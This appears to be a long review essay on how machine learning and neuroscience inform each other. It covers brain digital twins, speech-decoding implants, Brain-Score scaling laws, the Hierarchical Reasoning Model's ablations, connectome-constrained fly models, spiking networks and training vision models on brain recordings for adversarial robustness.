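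Similar models of the human brain predict fMRI-like maps rather than the activity of single cells. *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses one called TRIBEv2 to simulate whole experiments. The method generates stimuli, uses TRIBEv2 to predict the brain maps they would produce, and trains a second model to infer a stimulus's properties from its map. This is a cheap way to plan a study, but any mistakes in TRIBEv2 carry over into the results.

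### Forecasting the activity of a whole brain

The mouse twin predicts responses to what the animal sees. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how well models forecast a brain's activity from its own recent past. The researchers filmed almost the entire brain of a six-day-old zebrafish for two hours while the fish reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light. Flood-filling networks, the method Google developed for tracing neurons, picked out 71,721 cells.

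A model receives either the last 4 frames or the last 256 (about four seconds or four minutes) and must predict every neuron's activity for the next 32, which is roughly half a minute. Its score is the average size of its errors:

error = (1/N) · Σ|predicted − recorded|

Lueckmann and colleagues included two simple baselines, because slow signals are easy to predict. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts the neuron's typical response to the stimulus. The trained models generally beat both but still had plenty of room for improvement.

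The best model overall was a version of U-Net, which began as a program for finding neuron membranes. It took in the three-dimensional video directly, while its competitors used a list of activity levels for each cell. Those competitors seemed to make little use of other neurons' activity, which is surprising because neurons drive one another. The wiring map of the same fish, once complete, may help by showing which neurons a model should take into account. Nobody knows the noise ceiling, the best accuracy a forecast could reach, and there is no simple way to estimate it because the fish never goes through the same half-minute twice.

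### Pretraining across animals and people

Pooling recordings from different animals is hard because a given neuron in one monkey has no counterpart in another. POYO, which Mehdi Azabou and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by treating each spike as a token, as a language model treats a word. Each token contains the time of the spike and a learned code for the neuron that fired it. Researchers can add a new animal by learning codes for its neurons while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The team trained the model on about 100 hours of recordings from seven monkeys and used it to decode their movements.

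Later models apply the same idea across species. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) pretrains on recordings from several species and tasks, then fine-tunes on people trying to speak. It produced the top entries on two public speech-decoding benchmarks. Those entries also combined 10 or 29 separately trained networks and used a language model to choose or merge their answers, so we can't tell from the ranking alone how much the animal data contributed. *MAS-BIT* (2026) trains one network on 16,872 attempted sentences from two people, with a separate input layer for each person. Ordinary speech recognition systems train on far more data, which explains the interest in adding recordings from monkeys.

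### Decoding speech

Speech decoders are the clearest practical success. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person meant to say. If someone means "please bring me a warm blanket" and the screen shows "please bring a warm basket", "me" is missing and "basket" is wrong, so the rate is 2 ÷ 6 = 33%.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on T15, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a transformer estimates which speech sound he is trying to make. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. When he copied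 sentences from a screen, the system reached 99.2% word accuracy.

Earlier results, most of them collected in the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, show how fast the field has moved:

| Decoder | Vocabulary | Word error rate | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 50 | 9.1% | 62 |
| Stanford, 2023 | 125,000 | 23.8% | 62 |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 1,024 | 25% | 78 |
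| T15, 2024 | 125,000 | 2.5% | About 30 |
| T15, 2026, speaking aloud | 125,000 | Under 1% | 30.6 |
| T15, 2026, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 3.5% | 49.7 |

Better algorithms explain only part of this, because the participants and their implants also differed, and the most accurate results came at the slowest speeds. Only the comparisons within participant T15 come close to isolating the effect of the software.

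Everyday use is harder than copying. Over nearly two years, T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, averaging about 11 words. He rated 53.3% of them as completely correct straight away, corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. With an error rate of 0.8%, about 92% of 11-word sentences should be perfect. If errors were evenly spread, a rate of 53% would mean that at least 6% of words were wrong. He marked strictly, often ran several sentences together and used an older decoder for most of the period, so the newest system may well do better. Even so, he chose it as his main way of communicating and kept a full-time job with it.

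Language models account for part of this accuracy. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) decoded T15's data without one and got 23.8% of characters wrong. Its network differed from Card and colleagues', so the gap between the two results doesn't measure the language model's contribution exactly. A good language model can also hide a poor brain signal by producing fluent text whatever input it receives. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes a method using recordings from outside the skull that scored 0.820 with real brain signals and 0.794 with noise. Implanted decoders receive a much stronger signal, and T15 could tell at once whether the screen showed the words he was trying to say.

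Researchers are now trying to restore the voice itself. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a system that turns brain signals directly into sound and let a former singer with ALS sing a scale. T15's implant connects to a computer by wires that pass through his skin. Paradromics (2026), which is developing a fully implanted device, announced in September that its first participant had used it to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

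### Does better AI give a better model of the brain?

None of these instruments has to work the way a brain does. More surprisingly, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues reported in 2014 that a network trained only to recognise objects predicted the activity of IT neurons better than models designed for the purpose. Networks that recognised objects more accurately also tended to predict the neurons better. It looked as though engineers would give neuroscientists better theories of vision just by improving their products.

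Brain-Score, which DiCarlo's group launched in 2018, made this testable. It is a public leaderboard that scores any vision model against recordings from several areas of the monkey visual system. It also has behavioural tests, which check whether a model confuses the same objects as people and monkeys do. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used its benchmarks to score more than 600 networks of different sizes, most of which they had trained themselves on varying amounts of data. They fitted two curves, in which C is the computation used for training in units of 10¹³ operations:

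neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

The first curve levels off at 0.48 regardless of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation closes about 31% of the remaining gap, so the gains keep shrinking. The second curve keeps rising towards a perfect score, but very slowly. According to its formula, reaching 0.9 would take around 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a model, so the perfect score is a long extrapolation. Within the tested range, though, larger networks made more human-like mistakes without becoming much better models of the neurons.

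Adding training pictures improved the match to brain activity more than adding weights did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that ten times the computing power should go toward about five times as many pictures and a network only twice as large. The type of picture also matters, since training on handwritten digits barely improved the match.

Other researchers think that the match is getting worse. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 ready-made networks on recordings from IT cortex. A small network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one with 84.9%. Among the best predictors at each level of accuracy, predictions of the neurons got worse as ImageNet accuracy rose. Linsley and colleagues (2025) later put the turning point on Brain-Score at around 70% accuracy.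 They suspect that the newest networks succeed by using backgrounds, textures and watermarks, which matter less to a monkey or a person.

The 2023 result came from recordings of only 95 neurons in two monkeys, each of which saw 14 pictures shown at many positions. The researchers found the same trend in three larger IT datasets on Brain-Score, so it isn't specific to those pictures. But Gokce and colleagues found no such reversal in 2026. Among the networks they trained on labelled photographs, the more accurate ones still matched brains better on average, though the gains shrank near the top. Ready-made networks from the same library that Linsley's group used also showed this levelling off. The two groups fit their maps differently, and an average over many brain areas could hide a fall in IT alone. There is good evidence that better AI has stopped producing much better models of vision,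 but researchers still disagree about whether it now produces worse ones.

Different training data can improve the match. Linsley and colleagues collected maps of the parts of pictures that people consider important for recognising an object, then penalised networks during training for relying on other parts. Six networks trained this way predicted the IT recordings significantly better than the best ordinary network. Fine-tuning on brain recordings has had a smaller effect so far. When Gokce and colleagues tried it on a small vision transformer, its average match rose from 0.529 to 0.535 and its object recognition accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

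The recordings may be part of the problem. Most benchmarks use recordings from animals or people who are only looking at pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with recordings from two monkeys that viewed the same 1,320 images passively and during a recognition task. The networks matched the monkeys' brain activity less well during the task.

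### Language models and the problem of easy controls

Early studies of language models were even more encouraging than those of vision. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, and on one dataset the best model reached the noise ceiling. In 2023 Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth reported that predictions of fMRI responses to stories kept improving with model size, up to 30 billion parameters.

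Tests on language recordings, however, can overstate how well a model predicts brain activity. Brain activity changes slowly compared with the flow of words, so two neighbouring moments look alike whatever the person is hearing. If researchers assign moments at random to the fitting and test sets, a model can score well just by encoding which moments are close together. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simple feature encoding only this closeness could beat large language models on a widely used dataset.

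*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) tested language models against several such controls, including random features that change as slowly as the language models' real features and models that received the context in reverse. On recordings from electrodes in people's brains, the real features scored 0.078 below the strongest control in one dataset and 0.044 below in another. This is a harsh test, because the best of several controls will sometimes beat the real features by chance. But the real features also failed to beat four of the five types of control when compared with each type separately.

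The real features beat the controls in some individual comparisons, so we can't conclude that language models capture nothing about how brains process language. But a high score without matched controls is weak evidence, and many of the earlier results lacked such controls.

### Control as a harder test

If a model captures what makes a neuron fire, researchers should be able to use it to design pictures that make the neuron fire more or less. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two versions of the network ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers slightly alter the training pictures to fool the network and teach it to give the right answer anyway.

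1. The team recorded a monkey's IT neurons while it looked at 800 photographs, and fitted a linear map from each network to each recording site. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.
2. For the five most reliable sites, they took ten photographs and used each network to alter them in 11 steps, from a version that should suppress the response to one that should increase it.
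3. The next day they showed the altered pictures to the monkey and compared its responses with the intended ones.

The correlation was 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The team also made pictures for which one network predicted a strong response and the other a weak one. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. Binxu Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger version with ten networks and five monkeys, in which adversarially trained networks again gave the best control.

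*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model that predicts brain activity well can still fail to control it. Broad shapes vary a great deal between natural pictures, but some other features, such as very fine texture, vary little. A model's mistake about a feature that hardly varies barely affects its predictions, so the fitting procedure does little to correct it.

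Suppose a neuron responds only to feature 1, so its response is y = x₁, but the fitted map is ŷ = x₁ + 5x₂. If x₁ typically varies by 10 between photographs and x₂ by only 0.1, the error is about 0.5 against a signal of 10, and the correlation between predicted and actual responses is above 0.99. The researchers then change a picture so that its features move one unit in the direction that raises ŷ fastest. Most of that change is in x₂, which doesn't affect the neuron. The map predicts that the response will rise by 5.1, but it rises by only 0.2.

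All three reports come from one group at Harvard, and the detailed comparison covers ten recording sites. Still, the result is useful because hundreds of vision models now have nearly the same prediction score, and a test of control can distinguish models that this score can't.

### Instruments and explanations

The evidence suggests that machine learning is helping neuroscience more each year as a source of tools, but that its recent progress has done much less to improve models that explain the brain. Neuroscientists used transformers, pretraining and language models in digital twins or speech decoders soon after engineers had developed them, which saved hours of recording or increased the number of words decoded correctly. AI contributed a great deal to explanatory models in the years after 2012, but further gains in explaining vision seem to depend on things that neuroscientists have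 to supply themselves, such as more recordings, data on human behaviour and harder tests.

Large models are worse for explaining the brain, because nobody can follow what millions of weights are doing. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a large network that predicted the responses of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area, and compressed it into much smaller networks. These could still predict the responses of individual neurons, and small networks also worked for V1 and IT. One of the small models responded to dots, and it was simple enough that the researchers could work out how it detected them and propose a circuit for others to look for in a real brain.

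## Controlled comparisons: do brain-inspired designs beat ordinary ones?

Some researchers try to improve AI by copying features of the brain, such as its rhythms, wiring or spikes. Their papers usually report that the new system beats an older one. This is weak evidence that the copied feature helped, because the two systems often differ in several ways at once, and the researchers have more reason to tune the new system well than the old one.

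A fair test gives the brain-inspired system and an ordinary one the same data, computation and tuning effort. If the brain-inspired system still performs better, removing the part borrowed from neuroscience and testing again (an ablation) shows whether that part explains the advantage.

A comparison can easily fail to match the computation two networks use, because many brain-inspired networks contain loops and so use the same weights several times for each answer. A network with 27 million weights that runs 16 times does about as much computation as a network with 432 million weights that runs once. *CHASE* (2026) reports that looped language models beat ordinary models with the same number of layers, but predicted text less well than deeper ordinary models that used the same computation. The difference can be small. In one comparison in the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026), a looped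 model had a prediction loss of 2.81, against 2.78 for an ordinary model with nearly twice as many weights and the same computation.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has had more of this testing than most brain-inspired designs. Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released it in June 2025. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, explain, higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do, and the brain has both slow rhythms (4–8 cycles a second) and fast ones (30–100). HRM imitates this with two small transformers, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker". It solves a puzzle as follows:

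1. The program converts the puzzle into a set of numbers, x.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state: z_fast ← f_fast(z_fast + z_slow + x).
3. The slow module updates once, using the fast module's result: z_slow ← f_slow(z_slow + z_fast).
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, then reads an answer from the slow state.
5. In an outer loop, the model either stops or starts again from the states it has reached, up to 16 times. During training, the program scores the answer and adjusts the weights after every round.

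Each module has four layers, so a full run passes through 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers, although the model stores only eight.

HRM has 27 million weights, very few by current standards. Its developers tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from two or three examples of one coloured grid turning into another, then applies it to a new grid. They reported a score of 40.3% after training on about 1,000 examples, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. HRM also solved 55% of a set of very hard sudokus, but the "near-perfect" accuracy in the company's announcement came from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

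Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse cortex, using a measure of how many independent directions a system's activity varies in:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance in one direction. Activity that varies equally in four directions scores 4, and activity that varies in only one scores 1. The slow module scored 90 and the fast one 30, a ratio of 3.0, compared with about 2.25 in the mouse cortex. The two modules of an untrained HRM showed no such difference. The developers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they did not restrict the slow module's activity to see whether the model then solved fewer puzzles.

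### Where HRM's gain came from

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored more than twice as high on ARC-AGI-1 as a transformer of the same size. But HRM also had the adaptive outer loop, which the transformer lacked, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the loop from that of the hierarchy.

In August 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published a fuller analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then put an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights into HRM's training program, including its outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

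The outer loop mattered far more. Allowing a second round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using extra rounds during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one.

ARC Prize also found that HRM was less general than its score suggested. When the model answers a puzzle, it receives an identification number instead of the puzzle's worked examples. It must have learned the rule for that number during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle that wasn't in its training set. When ARC Prize trained it only on the worked examples from the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%.

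ARC Prize points out that HRM's outer loop closely resembles the Universal Transformer, which machine-learning researchers published in 2018. A defender of HRM could argue that the loop is brain-like too, since brains are full of feedback, and Wang and colleagues link it to brain rhythms that control when learning happens.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed the biology altogether. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network for both jobs. She interprets the slow state as the model's current answer and the fast state as its working notes. The published scores were 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, with 7 million weights. ARC Prize got 40% and 6.2% when it repeated the training. The sudoku results show which changes helped:

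| Version | Hard sudokus solved, % |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 |
| TRM | 87.4 |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4 |
| TRM with a single state | 71.9 |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5 |

HRM's training shortcut works out weight changes from only the last update of each module, as if everything earlier were fixed. This saves memory, and Wang and colleagues also defended it as more biologically plausible, because a brain is unlikely to store a full history of its activity. But the shortcut hurt HRM's performance. TRM instead traces errors back through a whole cycle of updates, which accounts for 31 percentage points of its accuracy on these sudokus.

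Small puzzle solvers should also be compared with general models. ARC Prize (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, for $2.20 a puzzle. TRM scored 6.2% and cost nearly as much, $2.10 a puzzle, because it has to be trained on the test puzzles' examples.

### What remains of the two speeds

Later work has mostly confirmed that HRM doesn't need two separate modules. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, compared separate and shared modules with equal numbers of weights. Sharing was better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate modules were slightly better on sudoku and the Game of Life (a cellular simulation), and the two were nearly equal on arithmetic. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, raised HRM's sudoku score from 54.5% to 96.9%, mainly by training it on more varied puzzles and pooling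 many varied attempts. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that other looped transformers also improve their answers step by step, while single-pass networks do not.

These results count against separate modules, but not necessarily against different speeds. TRM still updates its answer less often than its working notes. In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, tested speed more directly. Their network has one state, s, and one update rule:

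s ← (1 − a)·s + a·(new output)

Each part of the state has its own rate, a. A part with a = 1 keeps only the latest output. A part with a = 1/49 changes slowly, so an output from 30 steps earlier still has 54% of the weight of the newest one. The program reads its answer only from the slower half.

With every rate set to 1, the network solved 55.0% of the hard sudokus. A single shared rate of 1/7 raised this to 81.9%, and a spread of rates from 1 to 1/49 raised it to 91.2%. TRM, with the same computation and number of weights, reached 88.3% at its best and 77.3% at the end of training. So a mixture of fast and slow memory seems to help, by about nine points over a single intermediate rate. That estimate comes from two training runs per version and one choice of shared rate, and another rate might narrow the gap.

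This is the part of HRM most likely to prove useful in ablation tests. Neuroscience deserves only some of the credit, because by 2014 engineers had already built networks whose parts updated at different speeds.

### From puzzles to language

Sapient has since applied the design to text. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights for about $1,500. They report that it performs about as well as open models with two to seven billion weights while using 96 to 432 times less computation.

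They also changed the training method. Ordinary language models learn by predicting every word of a text, but HRM-Text learned only to predict answers to questions. It could also read a whole question at once, where most language models read from left to right. To its credit, the company tested these changes one at a time, with equal computation. The table gives the scores on a general-knowledge test (MMLU) and two mathematics tests:

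| Model with a billion weights | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer, predicts only answers | 47.7 | 69.8 | 47.0 |
| Transformer, also reads the whole question at once | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM, with both changes | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |

The HRM design accounted for between a quarter and two-fifths of the total gain on these tests. It explains even less of the saving in computation. On GSM8K, the ordinary transformer in the third row nearly matched Olmo 3, an open model that used about 250 times more computation and scored 75.5. Most of that saving must come from the training method and the data, some of which consists of worked solutions written by larger AI models. HRM-Text's computation total doesn't include the computation used to produce those solutions.

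HRM still won when computation was equal. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, HRM scored 82.2, while an ordinary transformer with three billion weights scored 77.0. RINS, a looped design without separate fast and slow modules, scored 79.9. The company ran these tests itself, and its ordinary models may have had less tuning. The results are better evidence for HRM than the original puzzle scores were, but its lead over RINS, the best rival looped design, is only 2.3 points.

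*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) found a much larger benefit from having two speeds. A flat language model, which repeated the same block uniformly, got stuck at a loss of 7.6, while a two-speed version reached 4.18. A loss of 7.6 is like guessing among about 2,000 equally likely tokens (e^7.6), and 4.18 is like guessing among 65, so the flat model had barely learned to predict text. Since other researchers have trained flat looped models successfully, Han's result probably reflects an unstable baseline more than the value of hierarchy. In a comparison with equal settings, the two-speed model was also slightly worse than an ordinary four-layer transformer, with a loss of 4.90 against 4.70.

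### Models that use measured wiring

HRM borrows a general principle from neuroscience. A connectome-constrained model copies the actual wiring of a brain and uses machine learning to fill in what the map leaves out. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built one for the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Two model neurons are connected only if the map shows synapses between the real ones, and the strength of the connection is:

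strength = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse

The number of synapses comes from the map, and the sign of each connection comes from studies of the cells' chemistry. The sign is positive if the connection excites the receiving cell and negative if it inhibits it. Training finds the strength per synapse, which is the same for every connection between the same two cell types, as well as each cell type's response speed and resting voltage. The model has 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections, but only 734 numbers to learn.

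This saving depends on the assumption that one circuit repeats across the whole image, which is the same assumption that made convolutional networks practical. It is close to true for the fly's visual system, because the eye is a regular grid of lenses with a nearly identical column of cells behind each one.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model to estimate movement in video clips, without showing them any recordings of neural activity. They then compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether a cell responds more to light or to darkness for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. They also identified the two families of cells, T4 and T5, that respond to movement in particular directions.

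In ablations, the model with the real wiring but random values for its learned parameters still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but not for direction of movement. Models trained on the task but given only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring, predicted activity poorly.

This is a success for neuroscience that used methods from deep learning. It doesn't show that fly wiring makes a better motion detector than an engineer's network. Showing that would require comparing the two on the video task.

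### Fly wiring as a controller

Researchers have also connected fly wiring to simulated bodies to see whether it can produce behaviour. The most informative control here is a rewired network, made by repeatedly taking two connections, A→B and C→D, and swapping their ends to make A→D and C→B. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs but has different partners. If this network performs as well as the original, the specific wiring did not matter.

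Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx* why such controls are necessary. They connected a network with the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to the simulated body of a fly and trained the connections between the two. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs, because the trained connections could make use of almost any network.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) tested a controller with the wiring of a whole fly brain, which learned to move a simulated fly by trial and error. It did better than the controls, which were a rewired network that kept each neuron's number of connections, a random network and ordinary networks without loops. This is evidence that fly wiring helps to control a fly's body. It's less clear that the wiring would help with anything else, since it evolved together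 with that body.

The advantage may also depend on the choice of control. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent benefits of connectome wiring in trained networks largely disappeared when the control networks preserved each neuron's number of connections.

Guan and colleagues avoided the problem of trained connections by fixing every connection at its measured number of synapses. They took the leg-control circuits from two maps of male flies, including the one completed in September 2026. They stimulated two neurons that make a real fly start walking and recorded the output of the motor neurons. Only three overall settings could vary, and the team chose them with the same search for every network. For each map, they mainly compared the measured circuit with 30 rewired networks.

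Nine of the 30 rewired networks for the newer map, and 14 of the 30 for the older one, were at least as rhythmic as the real wiring. But in walking, the muscles that bend a joint must also alternate with those that straighten it. The team scored this as the average negative correlation between the two groups of motor neurons, so perfect alternation would score 1. On the newer map, the real wiring scored 0.31 and no rewired network scored above 0.14. On the older map, the real wiring scored 0.17 and no rewired network scored above 0.08.

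The researchers then swapped inputs between the opposing muscle groups and left nearly everything else unchanged. The score fell below zero, meaning the muscles now tended to pull at the same time. Swapping inputs within a muscle group preserved most of the coordination. The newer map met all the criteria the team had registered in advance for its main version of this test, while the older map missed some. The study shows that precise wiring can matter for one feature of a behaviour but not for another.

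The best-known demonstrations had no such controls. Three days after the male fly map came out, the software engineer Alex Wormuth announced a project to train it to play the video game Doom. According to Gizmodo, each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and a program translates the resulting activity into button presses. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells of a type that signals punishment in real flies. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, connected the map to Super Mario 64. TechSpot reported that an early clip showed Mario repeatedly flying into a wall.

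Wormuth's announcement doesn't mention comparing the model with a version whose wiring has been scrambled. Even if the model learns to play Doom well, researchers will learn little about flies unless the scrambled version plays worse after the same training. Good play also wouldn't be an advance in AI, since researchers had trained ordinary convolutional networks to play Doom by 2016.

### Spikes and memory

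Spiking networks copy the way neurons communicate. A spiking unit keeps a running total, V, that leaks away over time:

V ← λV + input

Here λ is a number below 1. When V passes a threshold, the unit sends a 1 and resets; otherwise it sends a 0. Sending only zeros and ones can save energy, because the receiving unit can add up weights without multiplying, and a chip can skip the zeros. The saving requires neuromorphic hardware, since an ordinary graphics processor does most of the arithmetic anyway.

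Many of the energy figures are therefore estimates. SpikeGPT (2023) calculates that its language model, with 216 million weights, would need 20 times fewer operations on a suitable chip. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' SpikingBrain (2025) has seven billion weights, but it ran on graphics processors, so its energy saving is also an estimate. The model was adapted from an existing transformer, Qwen2.5, and kept roughly nine-tenths of its benchmark performance. The SpikingBrain report also describes a 100-fold faster start on extremely long documents, but that speed comes from a form of attention that needs less computation and that non-spiking models can use too.

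In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a language model on Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip. In preliminary results, a model with 370 million weights was up to three times faster than transformers on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The models differed in design as well as hardware, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. That energy saving would be useful in a hearing aid or a drone, but these models are very small, and the results aren't evidence that spikes make a model more capable.

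Memory designs often cite the brain as well. Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, has a memory that keeps learning while the model is in use. Its developers compare it to the way people remember surprising events. The memory M changes as follows:

S ← ηS − θ · (slope of the error)

M ← (1 − α)M + S

A surprising input produces a steep slope and so a large change. The first line carries some past surprise forward, and α controls forgetting. This is gradient descent with two standard techniques, momentum and weight decay. Both parts helped in the developers' ablations, which supports the design but not the idea that neuroscience was needed to find it.

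*Mela* (2026) describes a model that consolidates memories during use, much as the brain is thought to turn detailed memories into more general ones. Because of concerns that TRM does not scale well, the model restores the hierarchy that TRM removed. HRM-Text's developers also found TRM unstable at a billion weights, so hierarchy may be more useful in large models than in puzzle solvers.

### Frontier models and the case for future borrowing

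There is no public evidence that any frontier model uses HRM's two modules, a measured connectome or spikes. The leading companies keep most details of their designs secret, though, so they could be using some of these ideas. According to The Transmitter, AI researchers have regained interest in recurrent networks, partly because transformers use so much energy, but newer designs such as Mamba don't necessarily resemble neural circuits either.

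Advocates of brain-inspired AI can argue that researchers have been copying the wrong things, since brains learn from far less data than language models do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while Meta trained Llama 3.2, a fairly small model, on nine trillion tokens. This gap is good evidence that better learning methods exist, but it doesn't show which method to copy, because children also see, touch and act, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped.

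Controlled tests of data efficiency have so far favoured ordinary engineering. In the BabyLM competition, researchers train language models on no more text than a child might hear. The 2024 winner combined two standard training objectives, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. HRM-Text's largest savings likewise came from its training method and data.

Brain-inspired learning rules might also help. The brain learns without storing a full record of its activity, and a machine that did the same would need less memory. HRM's shortcut is a discouraging example, but shortening the record isn't always harmful. When Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied how far back training traced errors, an intermediate distance gave the best results on unfamiliar arithmetic problems. They found that distance by trying eight settings, without using a theory of how brains learn.

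The argument about reward systems is harder to assess. Engineers can't test Marblestone's idea of borrowing the brain's innate training signals until neuroscientists describe those signals precisely enough to program.

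## Training experiments in vision: does brain data make models more robust?

Engineers who copy a brain's wiring or rhythms have to guess which features matter. Some researchers avoid this guess by training networks on recordings from the visual cortex. The network learns to recognise objects while also learning to represent pictures more as an animal or a person does. It may then pick up something useful that nobody has described. Most of these experiments address vision models' sensitivity to adversarial examples. "Alignment" in their titles means similarity between the network's representations and the brain's, not agreement with human values.

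### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) changed each pixel in a photograph of a llama by at most 1.5% of the range from black to white. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but an ordinary network labelled it a Komodo lizard with 99.63% confidence.

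To find such a change, δ, an attacker solves this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with the size of δ no greater than ε

Here x is the picture, y is the correct label and L is the network's loss. The limit ε can apply to the largest change in any pixel (L∞) or to the square root of the summed squared changes (L2). The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels in small steps that raise the loss. If a step exceeds the limit, PGD brings the picture back within it.

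Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a unit sums 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by only 0.01.

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, reasoned that if an altered picture looks the same to the viewer, activity in the visual cortex has probably changed little. A network with representations similar to the cortex's should then also be unaffected by the alteration.

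### Adding recordings to the loss

The training method adds a second term to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch with the recordings

The number λ sets how much weight the recordings get. The simplest measure of mismatch is prediction error, the average squared difference between the recorded responses and the responses predicted by an extra output layer added to the network. Li and colleagues object that this layer can compensate for many differences between the network's representations and the brain's, so the network itself may not have to change much.

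Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the representations directly, much as representational similarity analysis does. The researcher first subtracts each unit's average response, then calculates how similar the network's responses to pictures i and j are (Kᵢⱼ) and does the same for the brain (Mᵢⱼ):

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Mᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means the network and the brain have the same pattern of similarities, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. Suppose a network has one unit, which responds to a cat, a dog and a lorry with 1, 1 and −2, and a single neuron responds to them with 2, −1 and −1. Each value of K or M is the product of the responses to two images, and CKA = 9 / √(36 × 36) = 0.25. The score is low because the unit responds equally to the cat and the dog, while the neuron responds to them differently. Training reduces the mismatch by raising this score.

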